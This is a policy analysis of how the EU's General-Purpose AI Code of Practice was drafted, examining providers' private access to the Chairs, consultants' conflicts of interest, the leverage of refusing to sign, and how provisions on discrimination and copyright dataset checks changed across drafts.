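- Third draft: 158 on the general form and 107 on the one for Working Group 2.

Responses to each form fell by about 30% between the second and third drafts. We can't tell from the counts whether people stopped responding because they were tired, were satisfied or had given up. The counts add up to 998, still far below the total in the AI Office's closing message.

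Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop with the Chairs. With the third draft, the European Commission announced that the Chairs planned additional workshops for civil society organisations and for downstream industry. Van der Geest confirmed to Corporate Europe Observatory that civil society got one, but at the end of the process, "when they told us there would only be minor changes possible". If the Chairs said this, they were wrong, because the final text differed from the third draft in several major ways.

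By then, Reporters Without Borders had left the process. "We have not been heard", said its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, according to Eunews. Others stayed because they feared the code would become even weaker without them. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that continuing to take part let the authorities "rubber stamp" the result, but that leaving might lower the "bare minimums".

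### Bilateral meetings and the last version of the text

Model providers also dealt with the Commission directly. Corporate Europe Observatory reported a private meeting in January 2025 at which Google complained about the drafting process. Google and Microsoft sent lobby papers to member states, whose representatives on the AI Board would later assess the code. Critics also approached the Commission directly, with open letters to Virkkunen from civil society groups and from current and former members of the European Parliament. These contacts alone don't show that providers had an exclusive channel.

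Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made the most serious allegation on 30 June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that in the last weeks of drafting, the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". If so, these companies could object to specific sentences while everyone else was still working from the March draft.

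Paul Nemitz was a director at the Commission until he retired in 2025, so he may well have had good sources there. But he and Amin Oueslati, who works at the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, don't name the companies, give dates or explain how they know. They make the allegation in an opinion piece, where they urge the Commission to resist industry pressure. Regnier's denial came two months earlier, so it can't be a reply to this claim.

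Other accounts support parts of it. MediaLaws reported that drafting paused after the third draft because of the criticism it had received, and that "consultations with providers took place" before the final version. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, cited experts from the working groups who complained of a distinct lack of transparency in the final months. The complaint is more credible because the same experts said the process had been more open until around the third draft, so they were not simply opposed to the AI Office's methods. Torchio and Goodger also acknowledge contributions from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations that favour strong AI rules, so the brief's sources may overlap with those of other critics.

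On 27 June, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign* that the AI Office was planning a workshop for the following week on the final code and the "benefits of signing the Code". The report was based on an internal document that Euronews had seen. This was probably the provider workshop on Taylor Wessing's timeline. It took place at least a week before the code came out, and it would have been difficult to discuss a final code without revealing much of its contents. Taylor Wessing also lists a joint closing event in the same few days, so other participants may have learned about the contents almost as early. Nemitz and Oueslati probably meant something earlier, since they were writing that Monday about access the companies had already received.

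These accounts make it likely that providers were still talking to the Commission about the code after everyone else's last chance to comment. The evidence that some of them had the text itself is weaker and rests mainly on one article. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an academic paper, describes industry participation as shaping the code "to a significant extent", but it cites that article, by Nemitz and Oueslati, in its notes, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

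### The consultants and the Ombudsman complaint

The outside contractors Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS worked on the part of the process that ordinary participants depended on most. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors managed relations with stakeholders, collected questions and input to prepare meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments. A campaign group's comment may therefore have reached the Chairs partly through a consultant's summary, while a provider in a workshop could speak to the Chairs directly.

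The campaigners found closer business ties than earlier reports had suggested. Wavestone reportedly had no model providers among its clients, but it received a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, when it was already supporting the AI Office. Companies pay CEPS between €15,000 and €30,000 a year for membership, which includes input on its research priorities.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of maladministration by EU institutions but can't overturn a contract. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the Commission had not answered their earlier questions, and they planned to file the complaint on 4 June 2025. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* quotes them as saying that if a consultancy has "a vested commercial interest, the Commission should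 reject the contract".

The legal test is narrower than that. Under the EU's Financial Regulation, which governs the Commission's spending, a conflicting interest matters if it "can affect or risk the capacity to perform the contract" independently and impartially. Whether the interest mattered here depends on what the consultants did. It would be more troubling for Microsoft's business partner to summarise criticism of Microsoft for the people writing the code, even fairly, than to book meeting rooms for the AI Office, which would carry little risk.

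The Commission has documents that could help settle this. Carvalho's request on AsktheEU lists about eight, including the contract, a final report and reports on the "Progress of the Chapters". The last title suggests that the consultants tracked the drafting as well as the logistics, though those reports could be little more than schedules.

The complainants had a precedent in a 2020 case, mentioned by Kroet, in which the Ombudsman warned about giving policy-related contracts to companies with a vested interest in the market concerned. This was almost certainly the BlackRock case, in which the Commission had hired the investment company to study environmental and social rules for banks. Keating reports in *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor* that the Ombudsman found the Commission had not adequately considered conflicts of interest, and called for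 updated guidelines.

The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the AI consultants. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* covers a separate inquiry that is easy to confuse with this matter. In that inquiry, a member of the European Parliament complained about possible discrepancies between the Act and the code, not about the consultants.

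### Were there good reasons to close the doors?

Meeting model providers separately was reasonable in itself. The Chairs were writing rules about internal testing, security and risk management, and few people outside the companies knew how these worked in practice. A company is more likely to admit that its current testing is weak, or that it could accept a measure it has attacked in public, if journalists and campaigners aren't listening. Copyright gave providers another reason for caution. Rightsholders took part in the plenary while lawsuits over training data were under way, and anything a company told them about its data could have become evidence in court.

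Trade secrets and security are weaker reasons for this format. A provider workshop put competitors in the same meeting, and the Chatham House rule allowed all of them to use what they heard. OpenAI is very unlikely to have explained the weak points in its protection of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) to Google and Meta. That kind of information belongs in a bilateral meeting or a confidential written submission. The need for secrecy therefore supports some private contact with individual companies, but it does little to justify keeping academics and campaigners out of a meeting of about thirty firms.

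The drawback was that nobody outside the companies could challenge what they said. If a provider told the Chairs that outside experts could not test its models safely before release, independent evaluators in the plenary might have known of a way to do it, or of a competitor that already did. But they couldn't tell the Chairs this if they didn't know about the claim. The Chairs had their own expertise, and rival companies could contradict each other, but on many questions all providers shared an interest in a lighter rule.

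Minutes would have solved much of this problem without making participants much less candid. The Chatham House rule protects speakers' identities but lets others repeat what was said, so a two-page note listing the providers' main objections without names would have complied with it. The AI Office had planned for notes of roughly this kind from the start, which makes the apparent failure to distribute them harder to defend than the decision to hold closed workshops.

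### The marking code's open workshops

At the AI Office's first workshops for the marking code, on 17 and 18 November 2025, providers of generative AI systems instead met the Chairs together with developers of marking and detection tools, industry associations, civil society, international organisations and researchers. The European Commission published its report on the event with the minutes of all three meetings and the participant list.

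The first meeting covered the techniques that providers would have to use to mark AI-generated content, and whether these were feasible and effective. Companies that build such techniques also attended and could respond if a provider called one unworkable. The other two meetings covered the links between marking and labelling, and the rules for deepfakes and AI-written text. Participants raised exceptions for uses that deceive nobody and the risk that people would stop noticing labels if they saw too many. The Chairs had not yet written a first draft and invited further written submissions after the meetings, so anyone who disagreed with a point in the minutes could still respond before the draft was written.

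Torchio and Goodger had suggested two months earlier that the second code would give the Commission a chance to show better procedure. They also wanted official guidelines for drafting codes of practice, since EU law regulates how standards bodies work but largely lets the Commission decide how codes are drafted. The published minutes were an improvement, but the AI Office released them voluntarily, and without such guidelines it could return to closed workshops for the next code.

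## Does it matter to be outnumbered where nobody votes?

At a private meeting with the European Commission in January 2025, Google complained that "model developers [were] heavily outweighed by other stakeholders" in the drafting of the GPAI code. Corporate Europe Observatory, which reported the remark, said that only a superficial reading could support this claim. Model providers made up about 4% of participants by one estimate, but they had workshops with the Chairs that most participants could not attend.

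Saying that a group was outweighed claims more than saying it was outnumbered. The Chairs wrote the text and nobody voted, so a large group could get its way only by changing what the Chairs read, heard or believed. Greater numbers helped with that in a few places, but they had no effect on the providers' most powerful option, which was to refuse to sign.

### Why two lawyers thought providers needed more weight

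Padova and Thess set out the fullest version of Google's argument in August 2024, before drafting began. The trade association CCIA had commissioned their study to inform its own input on the code, as its head of communications told the IAPP. The argument in the CCIA study runs roughly as follows:

- Providers know the technology. Few companies develop GPAI models, and the AI Office, set up in May 2024, had yet to recruit a large part of its planned staff of 140. Somebody had to tell the drafters which rules would work.
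- Providers have to carry out the rules, and a party's say in the drafting should match its responsibilities afterwards.
- Padova and Thess read the difference between "participate" and "support" in Article 56(3) as a decision by the legislators to give providers more opportunities to comment, and to give their comments more weight.
- The code is voluntary. If it is unattractive, providers will rely on their own compliance programmes instead.

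In a later article for the IAPP, they applied this to the plenary that the AI Office had by then assembled, where providers made up around 4% of participants. They warned against "falsely equating all views", especially views with no technical basis, and feared that other participants might "hijack the process". The code could then become "a piece of paper" that very few providers relied on.

The point about providers' knowledge is sound, and the study is most convincing on how detailed each rule should be. A very detailed rule may suit one company's way of working but not another's, and may soon be out of date. The drafters could hardly judge that without asking the companies. This is a reason to listen to providers, but it doesn't require many of them. If a proposed test would take six months to run, one company can explain why in a page, and thirty more repeating it would add little.

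The fact that a company must carry out a rule doesn't settle how much say the company should have in writing it, because people who would suffer if the rule were too weak also have a claim to a say, as *Article 56* recognises.

The warning about an unsigned code is easier to compare with experience. Padova and Thess point to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which by their count had only two approved transnational codes of conduct and six national ones after six years. But companies had not been outnumbered in those cases. An association of cloud providers submitted one of the two transnational codes, and the legal commentators whom the study cites blame the poor uptake on cost and a "tortuous" process.

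The EU's 2018 code on disinformation fits their argument better. Online platforms, other technology companies and advertisers agreed on it among themselves, and a study for the Commission concluded that it had produced positive results. But statutory duties didn't back the code, so the companies chose how much to volunteer. The GPAI code, by contrast, sets out how to meet duties that exist whether or not anyone signs.

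Padova and Thess's evidence that the GPAI code was going off topic has little to do with how many participants each group had. They objected to know-your-customer checks and third-party audits, but both appeared in the AI Office's own consultation questionnaire, so a plenary made up entirely of model providers would have received the same questions.

### The reply from the other side

Corporate Europe Observatory argued that access to the Chairs mattered more than seats in the plenary. It also quoted an anonymous source at an AI governance non-profit, who said that large technology firms had bigger policy teams than all the civil society organisations put together. The source gave no figures and may have been exaggerating, but counting seats does hide differences in staffing, since one seat could stand for a whole department at Google or for a single employee who followed the code alongside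 other work.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain took the milder view that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. Nemitz and Oueslati were more concerned with what would happen after the drafting. They wrote that some people in the EU had made large companies' signatures "the currency of the Code's success", which let providers dilute the text by threatening not to sign.

Only model providers could threaten not to sign the code. When Reporters Without Borders walked out, the drafting continued. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that if the providers didn't sign, the code would be "a joke", and that the authorities would therefore concede "enough to get them to sign".

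These are all critics of the companies, but a journalist who covered the process described the Commission's incentives in much the same way. Luca Bertuzzi of the news service MLex spoke to Jahangir (2025) three days after the code came out, for *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*. He said that the Commission was under pressure to show that the AI Act did not hold back innovation, and that signatures from AI companies were the best way to do it.

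Bertuzzi also supported part of the providers' case. He said that under the Act, codes were meant to be developed with model providers, with contributions from others, and that the providers seemed unhappier with the result than anyone else. Their unhappiness is weak evidence about influence, because a company that had won most of its points would still have had reason to complain in July 2025, when the Commission was seeking signatures and had not yet published its guidelines on the same duties.

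### Seven channels of influence

"Influence" covers several different things here, and a larger group benefits from only some of them.

| Channel | What a larger group gains | Model providers' position in the GPAI code |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Nothing directly, since nobody votes | About 4% of participants |
| Written comments | More submissions, and more repetition of its main points | The same forms as everyone else |
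| Speaking time | More up-votes, and more applicants for speaking slots | The same rules as everyone else in open meetings |
| Private access | Little, because a crowded meeting leaves each company less time | Their own workshops with the Chairs |
| Technical information | Little, once somebody has explained the point | Sole knowledge of their own models and costs |
| The Chairs' own judgement | Something, if repetition persuades them | No Chair on a provider's payroll |
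| Refusal to sign | Nothing, and each refusal matters less | Available to them alone |

Up-voting is the clearest case in which group size matters, because the AI Office normally took only the ten most popular questions on Slido. Suppose 40 people from model providers and 100 from rightsholders' organisations attend, and everyone can up-vote as many questions as they like. If each group votes only for its own questions, ten rightsholder questions get 100 votes each and fill the list, while the most popular provider question gets 40 and goes unanswered. But a group whose question is chosen gets only an answer, or a few minutes of the Chairs' attention, and in January 2025 the providers could have raised the same question at their own workshop the following week.

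Numbers matter more in summaries of written comments. The Chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and published the second draft about three weeks after the normal comment period ended. At half an hour each, one person would have needed 177 hours to read them all. The Chairs had other jobs, so they presumably divided up the reading and relied partly on summaries, some of which consultants reportedly prepared.

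If providers submitted feedback in proportion to their 4% share of participants, they wrote about 14 of the 354 submissions. A summary stating that "most respondents" wanted stricter testing would make those 14 hard to notice. A summary that listed each distinct argument once would give one provider's point as much space as a point made by 100 campaigners. It is unclear which kind of summary the Chairs received. The feedback form included a question about the respondent's category, so the Chairs could have read the providers' answers separately. In August, Padova and Thess had asked the AI Office for something similar, a clear distinction between providers' input and everyone else's.

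Repetition can also influence the drafters directly. A Chair who hears the same objection from 50 organisations learns that it is widely held, and that ignoring it may cause trouble later with member states or the European Parliament. The repetition is weaker evidence that the objection is correct, particularly if the organisations copied it from one another. The Chairs' existing views probably mattered at least as much, because the Chairs decided which objections to accept. Padova and Thess's complaint that the Chairs were too academic was therefore about something more important than the 4%.

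Many participants also could not use their numbers to influence technical questions. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some in civil society praised the process as inclusive but said that its speed and the technical knowledge it required were barriers to entry. A working group on cybersecurity for model weights could have had hundreds of members, of whom only a few dozen were able to challenge a company's account of what was possible.

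### How strict can a voluntary code be?

A provider that signs the code has to pay for the measures in it, while one that refuses has to pay to prove compliance another way. If only cost mattered, a provider would sign whenever following the code cost no more than the alternative.

The table shows three imaginary providers and a code whose strictness is rated from 0 to 10. The costs are invented and given in millions of euros per year. The last column is the cost of the alternative divided by the cost of each point of strictness.

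| Provider | Cost of each point of strictness | Cost of proving compliance another way | Strictest code it would sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 24 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 24 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 4 |

The limit on the code depends on whose signatures the Commission thinks it needs. The limit is 4 if it thinks it needs all three, 6 if it thinks it can do without C's, and 8 if it thinks it needs only A's.

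Suppose the Commission needs A and B to sign, and 40 other participants convince the Chairs that the right level is 7. Following a code at 7 would cost B €28 million, against €24 million for going its own way, so B would refuse. If the Chairs know this and want B to sign, they stop at 6. If 400 participants made the same case, B's costs would not change, so the Chairs would still stop at 6. They would stop there even if the 400 persuaded them that 9 was right.

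The other participants matter below the limit. If the Chairs start out thinking that 5 is enough and the campaigners persuade them to choose 6, the code becomes one point stricter and B still signs. Good arguments from civil society could therefore have changed much of the GPAI code, except for measures that would have driven away a provider the Commission wanted.

In practice, the Chairs don't know B's costs. B can say that each point costs it €6 million, which would put its limit at 4, and only B's accounts would show that the true figure is €4 million. Private access and technical information make B's threat to refuse more effective, because B can present the higher figure with no independent expert there to dispute it.

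A threat not to sign also has to be conditional to work. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that Meta had announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. If so, the Chairs had no reason to make concessions to Meta, since none would have persuaded it to sign. Corporate Europe Observatory instead reported that Meta refused to sign without significant changes, which would have given Meta some leverage. Google only cast doubt on its participation. It later signed, and its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* describes the final version as closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the starting point. The drafters may have taken care to stay within what Google would accept, or Google may have been bluffing and would have signed a stricter text.

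### What a fallback does to the threat

Refusing to sign is less attractive if it might lead to something worse. Suppose a provider thinks there is some chance that the Commission would respond to a refusal by imposing binding common rules with a strictness of 8. These rules would cost A €24 million, B €32 million and C €40 million. If the chance is even, B's expected cost of refusing is €28 million, halfway between €24 million without common rules and €32 million with them, so B would now sign a code as strict as 7.

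| Chance that refusal leads to common rules | A signs up to | B signs up to | C signs up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 50% | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Certain | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The fallback has the most effect on C, which had the lowest limit. It works only if the providers expect the common rules to be demanding. If C expected the Commission to back down and impose rules with a strictness of only 3, those rules would cost it €15 million, less than the €20 million it would otherwise spend on proving compliance. C would then have more reason to refuse than before.

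The real fallback was weaker than the one in this example. Article 56(9) allows the Commission to set common rules if a code is late or inadequate, but not merely because companies refuse to sign it. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission would "have to" propose alternative rules if the large companies stayed out, which goes further than the Act does.

The fallback therefore mainly discouraged delay and a very weak code. Providers that dragged out the talks past August 2025, or bargained the text down until it no longer covered the duties in the Act, risked getting common rules instead. In the example, if the authorities would reject any code below 3, providers that fear common rules have no reason to push for 2.

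While the Chairs were drafting the GPAI code, the Commission's power to give a finished code "general validity" came closer to countering a boycott by providers. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission not to "underplay its hand", because it could adopt the code, perhaps in a stricter version, without the companies' signatures. The Commission never used this power, and the Digital Omnibus has since removed it. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the remaining option is to set common rules if a code is found inadequate. Since the Commission has already found the GPAI code adequate, providers negotiating its next version will probably have less to fear from refusing than they did in 2025.

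The Commission can still make refusal more expensive, for instance by asking non-signatories for more information. Bertuzzi described the message to companies as a choice between a "good guys list" and a "bad guys list". In the example, if staying out cost B €28 million instead of €24 million, its limit would rise from 6 to 7. Nemitz and Oueslati thought American courts might add to this cost by treating failure to follow the code as a lack of reasonable care when a model causes harm. This is speculative, but it shows how people outside the drafting could change the limit.

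All of this depends on companies believing that the regulator will follow through. Bertuzzi doubted it, because the Commission had not enforced its other digital laws very forcefully.

The Commission can also make signing the code less demanding without changing its text. Bertuzzi said that the Commission first suggested a grace period for signatories in private meetings with providers and admitted this only after press reports. Letting companies leave out chapters has a similar effect, since a provider that objects to the copyright rules can still sign the rest. But he pointed out that all the important providers might drop the same chapter, which would make it insignificant.

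A company's threat not to sign a code carries more weight when there are few companies, as a comparison with the marking code shows. That code had about 190 signatories within two months of publication, so hardly any single company could have made it fail by staying away. The GPAI code has 22, and losing two or three of the best-known names would have been embarrassing. Model providers are few in number, which explains both their low share of the plenary and much of their power outside it.

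### What research on consultations has found

Much of the research on numbers and influence in consultations comes from the United States. Federal agencies there publish a proposed rule, accept written comments from anyone, then issue a final rule. As with the EU codes, commenters have no vote. But the rules are binding, so a company can't defeat one by declining to sign. It can also go to court if an agency ignores its comments. The studies' findings on comments and meetings are therefore more useful for the GPAI code than their findings on who wins overall.

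Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic explanation of why small groups with a lot at stake often organise better than large groups with a little at stake each. If a rule would cost ten companies €5 million a year each, every one of them can justify hiring a lobbyist. If the same rule is worth the same total, €50 million a year, to the EU's roughly 450 million residents, each gains about 11 cents and will probably leave the lobbying to somebody else.

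On this theory, small groups have an advantage because they find it easier to organise. The theory fits the difference in staff between technology companies and campaign groups well, but it fits the plenary less well, because the hundreds of organisations there had already overcome the problem of organising. It also fits copyright awkwardly, because publishers and collecting societies have concentrated interests of their own.

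The best support for Google's complaint comes from Yackee and Yackee (2006), who analysed more than 30 US rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the final rules. Their influence also grew as their share of the commenters rose, so proportions seem to matter even where nobody counts votes.

Two things limit what the study shows about model providers. It measured business as a whole, and industry was the largest group in the consultation on the GPAI code, so the American result would predict substantial business influence if it applied directly. The pattern may also have another cause, since rules that could impose serious costs attract more business comments, and an agency may be more cautious about such rules however many comments it receives.

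Access to officials and the quality of comments may matter more than the number of commenters. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied the US Environmental Protection Agency's standards for toxic air emissions, a subject about as technical as the safety chapter of the GPAI code. *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises the results from 90 proceedings. Regulated firms sent the vast majority of detailed comments and dominated informal meetings with officials. Groups representing the people the rules protected sent a few general comments and seldom took part in the meetings.

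The American cases clearly resemble the provider workshops, but their imbalance was partly in who turned up. Campaigners and academics did turn up for the GPAI code, in large numbers and with detailed objections. The Regulatory Review also blames the courts, since agencies have to answer detailed comments to survive judicial review and regulated firms write most of those comments. The Chairs had no comparable duty to answer each comment, so a long technical submission gave a company less influence over them.

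Timing matters too. Yackee (2012), in an article on *ex parte* lobbying (private contact with officials outside the formal comment process), argues that interest groups often have important influence before an agency has proposed anything, when they can get items onto the agenda or keep them off it. The nearest equivalent for the GPAI code is the provider workshop of October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. Any measures the Chairs dropped then would never have appeared in a draft, so comparing the published versions can't reveal them.

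The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews American rules before they become final. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the text. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This is the American finding most relevant to the last months of the GPAI code, when providers were apparently still talking to the Commission after the other participants had sent their final comments. It is a correlation, though, and businesses may choose to lobby on rules they already expect to change.

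Campaigns that generate thousands of letters are the most direct test of whether numbers matter, but they are hard to study. Devin Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* notes that groups may decide whether to launch a campaign based on how likely they already think they are to win. It also finds that coalitions did better when they had more members of Congress on their side, but legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, while public interest groups ran most of the letter campaigns. His *Public Pressure* finds that campaigns concentrate on a small fraction of policies. Most commenters supported draft policies under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump, reflecting the partisan leanings of the groups that mobilised them.

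The number of letters is therefore a poor measure of public opinion, because it depends so much on who organised them. Little of this applies directly to the GPAI code, because only admitted participants could comment on the drafts and each could send only one response to the first draft. The closest equivalents were the open letters to the commissioner responsible. Judge-Lord's result on Congress suggests that the letter from current and former members of the European Parliament may have had more influence than extra signatures from campaigners, although the Parliament had no formal power over the code.

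A varied group of allies may have more influence than a large but uniform one. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that US agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisations. In the GPAI plenary, a joint position from a writers' association, a downstream software company and a group of safety researchers might have impressed the Chairs more than 50 similar letters from publishers. Such alliances would have been hard to form because participants had no full list of who else was taking part.

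By contrast, *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) found that business was less successful overall than citizen groups, based on the positions of more than a thousand non-state actors on EU legislation. The study measured success by how close the outcome came to what a group wanted, so a group could succeed without influencing anyone if the legislators already agreed with it.

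They also found that business could protect its interests when conflict between interest groups was low or when the European Parliament's role was restricted. Parliament's role was restricted in the drafting of the GPAI code, since the Chairs didn't need its approval. Conflict was high, at least on copyright, where rightsholders and companies fought over nearly every measure. Going by this study, providers should still have done better in the code than business usually does in EU legislation. However, the study's data come from ordinary lawmaking, and the code was a new kind of procedure.

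*From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, a later work by Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen, discusses the objection that their results may miss victories that business wins at the agenda-setting stage, before there is a proposal to measure. Their book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, concludes that business is no more influential than other interests, and that a group's lobbying success depends largely on whether public officials help or obstruct it. In the GPAI code, the officials who mattered most worked for the Commission, which had invited campaigners into the process but also badly wanted the companies to sign.

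## Whose objections changed the text?

Model providers got most of what they wanted on copyright checks for third-party datasets. The Chairs cut these checks back in the third draft of the GPAI code and left them out of the final version. On discrimination, Google and Microsoft got the change they had asked for in March 2025, but the final code partly reversed it. Providers did worse on outside evaluation of their models. They won exceptions early on but later failed to make the evaluation voluntary.

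### How to test a claim of influence

A company can ask for a change and get it without having caused it, because the Chairs may have planned the change already or somebody else may have persuaded them. To test a claim of influence, we can list what each group asked for and when, compare successive drafts to see whether the text moved closer to those requests or further from them, and then look for other explanations. The list has to include requests that failed. If a company makes 20 requests and its critics report only the three that succeeded, it looks powerful even though the other 17 failed.

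Because the AI Office did not publish the written comments on the GPAI code, most of the evidence comes from leaked lobby papers and groups that published their own positions. Two of Microsoft's papers are public because the company also lobbied the German government. *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), in Germany's public lobbying register (the Lobbyregister), shows that Microsoft sent the economy ministry a two-page paper on the second draft on 10 February 2025. It sent a five-page paper on the third draft on 8 April, nine days after the deadline for written comments.

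The most direct evidence comes from boxes the Chairs added to *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which explain what respondents had asked for and how the Chairs had reacted. The third draft has no comparable record for its most controversial changes.

The table follows three provisions from *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) to the final text.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
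|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory systemic risk | Mandatory, but excluding intentional misuse | Optional | Off the fixed list, but an example in a compulsory search for risks |
| Copyright checks on third-party datasets | "reasonable copyright due diligence" | Due diligence, assurances from the supplier and, if needed, random samples | "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No check |
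| Outside evaluation before release | "sufficient independent expert testing" | Required for some risks, under either of two conditions | Required, and harder to avoid | Required, with two exceptions |

### Discrimination

In the first draft, the Chairs listed six risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk would have to assess, including "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". The second draft kept discrimination on the list, with the example of automated systems that make high-stakes decisions about large numbers of people.

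Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted to member states. Both companies asked, in identical words, for discrimination to become an optional risk. In the third draft, the Chairs moved it to a list of risks "for potential consideration", so a provider had to examine it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

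The identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, or at least copied from the same template. It is weaker evidence of whether they persuaded the Chairs. The request also doesn't appear in the two-page paper Microsoft sent to the ministry in Berlin, so it may not have been among the company's main priorities. Microsoft sent a separate ten-page paper the same day, which would have had more room for the request.

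The Chairs gave a legal reason for the change. According to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), they wrote that such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's data protection law. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Discrimination fits that definition awkwardly, because a recruitment tool built on a small, old model can also discriminate.

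CDT disagreed on both points. It argued that existing laws did not deal with fundamental rights risks arising from the models themselves. It also cited research in which larger models were better at understanding a US dialect but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that pattern is general, at least some forms of discrimination do get worse as models become more capable.

The legal doubts seem to have come before the lobby papers. The AI Office's note about moving the list of risks into its own guidelines dates from December 2024, and in the same draft the Chairs set out criteria for choosing risks. These included whether a model provider could assess the risk, and whether companies or scientists had already shown how to do so. Discrimination was still on the mandatory list at that point, so the criteria did not force the Chairs to remove it, but they did make removing it easier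 to justify.

The criteria may also have given companies influence without lobbying. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society organisations pointed to the safety frameworks that the Chairs had cited in explaining the third draft, which were those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the Chairs preferred risks that companies already tested for, the companies' earlier choices helped determine what the code would cover.

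The letter's main complaint was that leaving these risks off the mandatory list would mislead providers about their duties. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen in similar terms, objecting that work on risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". The CAIDP, a policy group that belonged to three of the four working groups, told the AI Office that the draft had moved away from the spirit of the Act.

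These critics got about half of what they wanted. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires every provider to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them, but providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and the Chairs give non-discrimination as one example. A provider can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, but it has to consider the question first.

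The members of Parliament and the campaigners can reasonably claim some credit for this, because the Chairs made a change in the direction they had asked for. But their letters may not have been decisive. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, so a code that treated them as wholly optional might have had trouble passing the adequacy assessment.

### Checks on other people's datasets

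Providers train models partly on data that others collected, such as a public archive of web pages or a collection bought from a data broker. If the collector ignored copyright, the provider may be using material it has no right to use.

The first draft would have required a provider buying a collection of articles to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing the contract, but the Chairs only encouraged it to ask how the seller had dealt with authors' opt-outs.

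The second draft was much more demanding. The provider would have had to seek assurances about the articles' copyright status, whether the seller had lawful access to them, and whether the seller had stayed within the exceptions in copyright law. The provider would then have had to check that the assurances were plausible. If they were insufficient, as they often would be for a free public dataset, it would have had to examine the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents. Each step required only "reasonable and proportionate efforts", and the Chairs did not ask for a check of every work.

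In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* (2025), Microsoft recommended removing both the dataset checks and a neighbouring duty to ensure lawful access to copyrighted content. It argued that the two measures would reverse the burden of proof by requiring providers to show that they had complied before anyone had accused them. Google made the same argument, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The employers' federation BusinessEurope told the Swedish government that copyright was the "make or break" chapter.

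Writers wanted companies to list the titles used in training. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told the campaigners that without such a list, writers could neither complain nor check whether companies had respected their opt-outs.

The third draft's copyright section reduced the check to whether the seller's web crawlers had obeyed robots.txt, a file in which website owners list the pages crawlers should leave alone. The provider in our example would have had to make reasonable efforts to find this out, and looking at the seller's website could have been enough. The check would not have covered, for instance, pirated books that somebody had shared as a download.

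The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) omits even that question and keeps only a clause noting that copyright law still applies to content that third parties have scraped and signatories then use. Signatories are therefore as liable as before if a dataset turns out to be unlawful, but the code no longer commits them to check.

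This is the strongest case for provider influence among the three provisions. Providers asked for the deletion in writing, and the text moved towards their position twice, although rightsholders wanted the opposite. The legal explanation is also weak here, because the Act requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law in general, not just when a company runs its own crawler. Open Future's *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025) called the third draft's focus on web crawling a "rather curious limitation". In their note introducing that draft, the Chairs described the copyright section as simpler and clearer, but didn't explain why they had narrowed the dataset check.

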